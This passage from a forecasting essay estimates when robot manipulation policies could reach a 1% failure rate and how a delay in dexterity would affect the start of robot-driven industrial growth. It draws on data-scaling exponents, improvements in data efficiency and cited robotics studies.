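| 12 months | 3.0 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 24 months | 6.0 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 7.1 |

The projected dates for reaching a 1% failure rate range from late 2029 to mid-2047. Halving the data needed brings the date forward by exactly as much as doubling the supply, so better methods matter most when supply grows slowly. They bring the date forward by 14 years if data doubles every 24 months, but by less than 2 years if it doubles every 6 months.

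The starting point combines Xiaomi's curve with another company's 500,000 hours of data. It implies that a model like Xiaomi's would fail about 9% of the time after pretraining on that much data, but nobody has tested this. Starting from Xiaomi's own 100,000 hours instead adds 2.3 doublings of data to every case.

### The exponent matters most

Each halving of the failure rate takes $1/a$ doublings of data, or 3.3 at Xiaomi's exponent. Getting from 25% to 1% takes more than four halvings, so a small change in the exponent greatly changes the amount of data needed.

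| Exponent | Hours needed for 1% failure | Years if data doubles yearly | Years if data needed also halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 million | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 62 million | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.304 | 800 million | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 195 billion | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 billion billion | 41.8 | 20.9 |

If Xiaomi ran 80 trials per model, sampling error alone would leave the scaling exponent uncertain between about 0.1 and 0.5. If data doubled every year and methods did not improve, the failure rate could then reach 1% as early as late 2030 or as late as 2068.

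The later dates also assume more data than anyone could pay for. At the estimated cost of Chinese gripper recordings, 195 billion hours would come to over $2 trillion. If the exponent is 0.2, the data would have to stop doubling long before the 18.6 years were up.

This is a serious problem for forecasts of general dexterity, because the exponents measured on unfamiliar tasks are low. Sartor and Thompson's average was 0.16, and the results from Open-HumanWAM's mixed pretraining imply about 0.10. Even at those exponents the table is optimistic, because it starts from a 25% failure rate and robots fail far more often on tasks nobody has demonstrated. If the low exponents hold, recordings alone won't produce general dexterity at any plausible rate of collection.

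Exponents can be much higher for a single job. *FOMI* (2026), which introduces a force-feedback interface for recording demonstrations without a robot, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 25, 50 and 100 demonstrations per contact-heavy task. Average success rose from 42.0% to 59.1% to 78.4%, which implies an exponent of about 0.71. A hundred demonstrations took roughly an hour to collect. If the trend continued, reaching 1% failure would take about 75 hours of data collection per task, although Lin and colleagues' results suggest that repeated demonstrations would stop helping before then. A company that needs only one job done could therefore get a reliable robot long before the dates in the table.

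### Exponential supply and constant supply

At its average rate of about 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI adds about 520,000 hours of data a year. That is slightly more than yearly doubling would add in the first year, but doubling would add more in each later year.

| Supply and methods | Years to 5% failure | Years to 1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data doubles yearly, fixed methods | 3.0 | 10.6 |
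| 10,000 hours a week, fixed methods | 6.7 | about 1,500 |
| Data doubles yearly, data needed halves yearly | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 hours a week, data needed halves yearly | 1.6 | 7.5 |

With fixed methods, robots won't reach a 1% failure rate unless data collection keeps accelerating. To collect 800 million hours, a company would have to record about 400 million of them in the final year, a weekly rate roughly 760 times Generalist AI's. That would take over half a million people working full-time and cost nearly $5 billion. A very large company could afford it, but only if it expected a lot of revenue from the robots.

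If better methods halve the data needed every year, as in the last row, a company that never speeds up its collection still gets to 1% in 7.5 years, because by then it needs only about 4.4 million hours. A forecaster who is confident about improving methods therefore doesn't need to assume exponential data growth, but the date then depends on whether methods improve that fast.

### How fast methods improve

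*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), a language-model study, offers a workable way to measure improvements in data efficiency. Researchers fit a power law to the old method's error at several amounts of data, then calculate how much data the old method would need to match the new one. If it would need four times as much, the new method halves the data requirement twice.

In a small example from FOMI, the policy succeeded 70.5% of the time with 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task. Matching that rate would take about 65 robot-free demonstrations, based on their curve, so each teleoperated demonstration was worth about 2.6 robot-free ones. But people recorded robot-free demonstrations 2.1 times as fast, which cancels most of teleoperation's advantage.

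Several recent projects report needing two to four times less robot data:

- Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, tested a policy from Mimic Robotics and BMW on sorting soft car parts into slots. With a quarter of the action data, it beat two rival policies trained on all of it.
- In *UMI-Bridge* (2026), a policy trained on handheld recordings and a quarter of the robot demonstrations averaged 77.5% success on two tasks. A policy trained on all the robot demonstrations, without the handheld recordings, averaged 62.5%.
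- In *DexRoam* (2026), adding 50 human demonstrations per task roughly halved the robot demonstrations needed. With no robot demonstrations at all, the robot never succeeded.

These savings mostly come from replacing one kind of data with another. Mimic's policy started from a network trained on millions of hours of general video and on video of the test tasks. Cheaper substitutes can make the data supply grow faster, but also treating them as improvements in method would count the same gain twice.

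Generalist AI claims faster progress. GEN-1 came five months after GEN-0 and, in some tests, needed a tenth as much task-specific data. If that were a trend, the data needed would halve every six weeks. But GEN-1 differed from GEN-0 in much more than its methods, and the saving was in fine-tuning data, while the formula is about pretraining data.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* has the same limitation. Generalist had been pretraining the model for over eight months, changing its architecture and algorithms as well as adding data. The company says more pretraining keeps making new tasks easier to learn, and it does "not yet see where that curve asymptotes". That is encouraging for robots that must learn new jobs quickly, but it doesn't show how much less pretraining data the new methods need.

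Language models have a longer record, though mostly for computing power rather than data. One estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, halving the computation needed about every nine months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models, or a halving every 20 months at best. Much of the difference came from algorithms that help more as models get larger, so a halving time measured on small robot models might be wrong for large ones.

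Progress can also come in jumps. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that repeating the data and combining several models, which takes more computation, gave a 17.5-fold saving in data when a language model continued its training on new material. A saving of that size in robot pretraining would remove 4.1 of the 10.6 doublings at once. But running several models might make a robot too slow, and nobody has shown that the saving carries over to robots.

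A halving time of one year is a guess. With a two-year halving time and data doubling yearly, reaching 1% would take 7.1 years instead of 5.3. A company could measure the halving time by pretraining a new model on the same 20,000-hour dataset every year and running the same robot trials, but no published results show that any company has done this.

### What could bring the dates forward

Practice on real robots can reduce failures without new demonstrations. Amin and colleagues roughly halved failures this way on some tasks, a reduction that would take 3.3 doublings of data at Xiaomi's exponent. If practice reliably halved failures, a robot trained on recordings would only have to reach 2% failure before practice took it to 1%. With data doubling yearly and fixed methods, that would take 7.3 years instead of 10.6.

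Each round of practice on box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which a person could step in. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take nearly a million attempts per round. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pool their attempts to improve a shared policy without extra demonstrations or human corrections. The method starts with a policy already trained for the task, so it should help more with reliability on that task than with learning unfamiliar ones.

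AI systems could also do the research themselves. *ENPIRE* (2026) gives coding agents physical robot stations that reset scenes and check results automatically. The agents study the failures, consult published research and rewrite the training code. *SEAR* (2026) compares how well seven language models improve robots on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. In one mode, the agent collects attempts, selects training data from them, fine-tunes $\pi_{0.5}$ and decides what to try next.

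If agents like these cut the halving time from twelve months to three, reaching a 1% failure rate would take 2.1 years with data doubling yearly. But the agents can't speed up physical trials, such as a robot folding a box. Confirming small gains in reliability takes thousands of trials, so the number of robots available for testing could limit the pace of research. Good simulators would relax that limit. A general-purpose AI that could control robots without demonstrations, as Auriga does in simulation, would make the data curve largely irrelevant.

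Employers can also make the work easier for robots. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because people designed every process for workers with hands. By Xu and colleagues' fitted curves for a simulated peg task, widening the clearance from 5 mm to 10 mm reduced the demonstrations needed for 90% success by almost six doublings. A factory might get a similar benefit from a guide pin or a tapered hole.

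Redesigning the workplace already works in warehouses, where some robots handle items with over 99% reliability, according to interviews with roboticists in *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). These robots reached a 1% failure rate with far fewer than 800 million hours of recordings because the job is simple and the operator can arrange the building around them.

People disagree about how much factories would gain from more dexterous robots. Rivière and Denain describe the view that specialized machines already do most of the repetitive manual work, so few dexterity bottlenecks remain. The opposing view is that general robots would let smaller firms automate even if they can't justify a custom assembly line. If there are few bottlenecks, projected dates for household dexterity are little help in predicting when manufacturing could expand.

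### What could push the dates back

The most damaging possibility is that failures level off. Suppose 3% of attempts fail however much gripper data the model has. This curve then fits Xiaomi's trials about as well as the simple power law:

$$F(D)=0.03+0.22\left(\frac{D}{20{,}000}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

A scaling curve in which the failure rate levels off above 1% also matches the measurements, giving failure rates of 47%, 31% and 25% at 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. With this floor, reaching 5% would take 27 million hours of data, compared with 4 million without it, and no amount of data would reach 1%. A quarter of attempts still fail at 20,000 hours, so the measurements can't show whether such a low floor exists, and any projected date for 1% has to assume there isn't one.

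Missing touch data could cause such a floor, as could weak or unreliable hands. In Xu and colleagues' peg task, the projected date would move later without bound as the clearance approached the precision limit.

A scaling curve measured on old hardware may also predict performance on new hardware poorly. On Chisari and colleagues' four tasks with dexterous hands, $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 27.6% success and the Mimic policy 82.8%. On two of those tasks with simple grippers, the two policies averaged about the same. A company that switches to a more capable hand could therefore see its policy start from a much higher failure rate.

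The formula also assumes that new hours will be as useful as the old ones. Xiaomi's smaller datasets were fractions of a single varied collection, and a company that keeps recording the same kinds of homes and jobs will get less from each doubling. If each doubling of hours adds only 59% more useful variety, the exponent per hour falls from 0.304 to about 0.2, and reaching a 1% failure rate takes about 18 doublings instead of 10.6.

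A robot could reach a 1% failure rate on four familiar jobs and still be too slow or fail at new tasks. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, though robots can make up for some of this by working longer days. They consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. General dexterity should therefore come later than the 1% date unless one of the faster routes works.

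### How a delay reaches industrial growth

Robot-driven industrial growth needs AI that can plan and manage production, as well as robots that can do enough of the manual work. If these arrive at dates $T_C$ and $T_M$, the growth starts at

$$S=\max(T_C,T_M).$$

A delay in dexterity therefore pushes back the overall date by its full length only if robots are already the last requirement. The table uses 2031 as the date for capable robots, which comes from the case where each year the available data doubles and the data needed halves, and then adds a five-year delay. The 2030 and 2050 dates for cognitive AI come from Binder, and 2035 is an extra case.

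| AI can do the cognitive work | Growth starts with robots ready in 2031 | Growth starts with robots ready in 2036 | Delay to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |
| 2035 | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | None |

The two dates may not be independent. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work includes real-time control and predicting how objects will move. If he is right, capable robots would follow cognitive AI after a fairly short lag, and a slow data curve could delay growth by no more than that lag. Even an exponent of 0.1 would then have little effect on the start date. If robot control instead needs physical experience that cognitive AI can't replace, the start date would still depend on the data curve.

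Growth can also begin before robots can do everything. Binder allows for 20-fold growth, or 4.3 doublings, while one task in 20 still needs humans. At his rate of about one doubling a year, robots could master the last tasks four years after growth begins without slowing it. If the economy also gave up fossil fuels, he puts the doubling time closer to two years, which would give robots more than eight years.

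The earlier estimate was that industrial output could triple without robots doing any manual work. Electricity might limit output before the shortage of workers does. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. If output needs electricity in proportion, it can't triple for about five years, so if robots arrived a few years late, growth might be only slightly slower.

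That allowance is probably too generous, because Binder's electricity figures already assume that robots help build the power plants. If only people built them, generation would grow more slowly, and construction labour could be the limiting factor. In that case, robots that could work outdoors would speed up growth well before they could do housework.

Building the robots takes time too. Binder expects production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. Companies are unlikely to build that many before the robots are dexterous enough to sell, so any delay in dexterity would also delay most of this growth in production. The delay would be shorter if existing robots needed only a software update to become useful.
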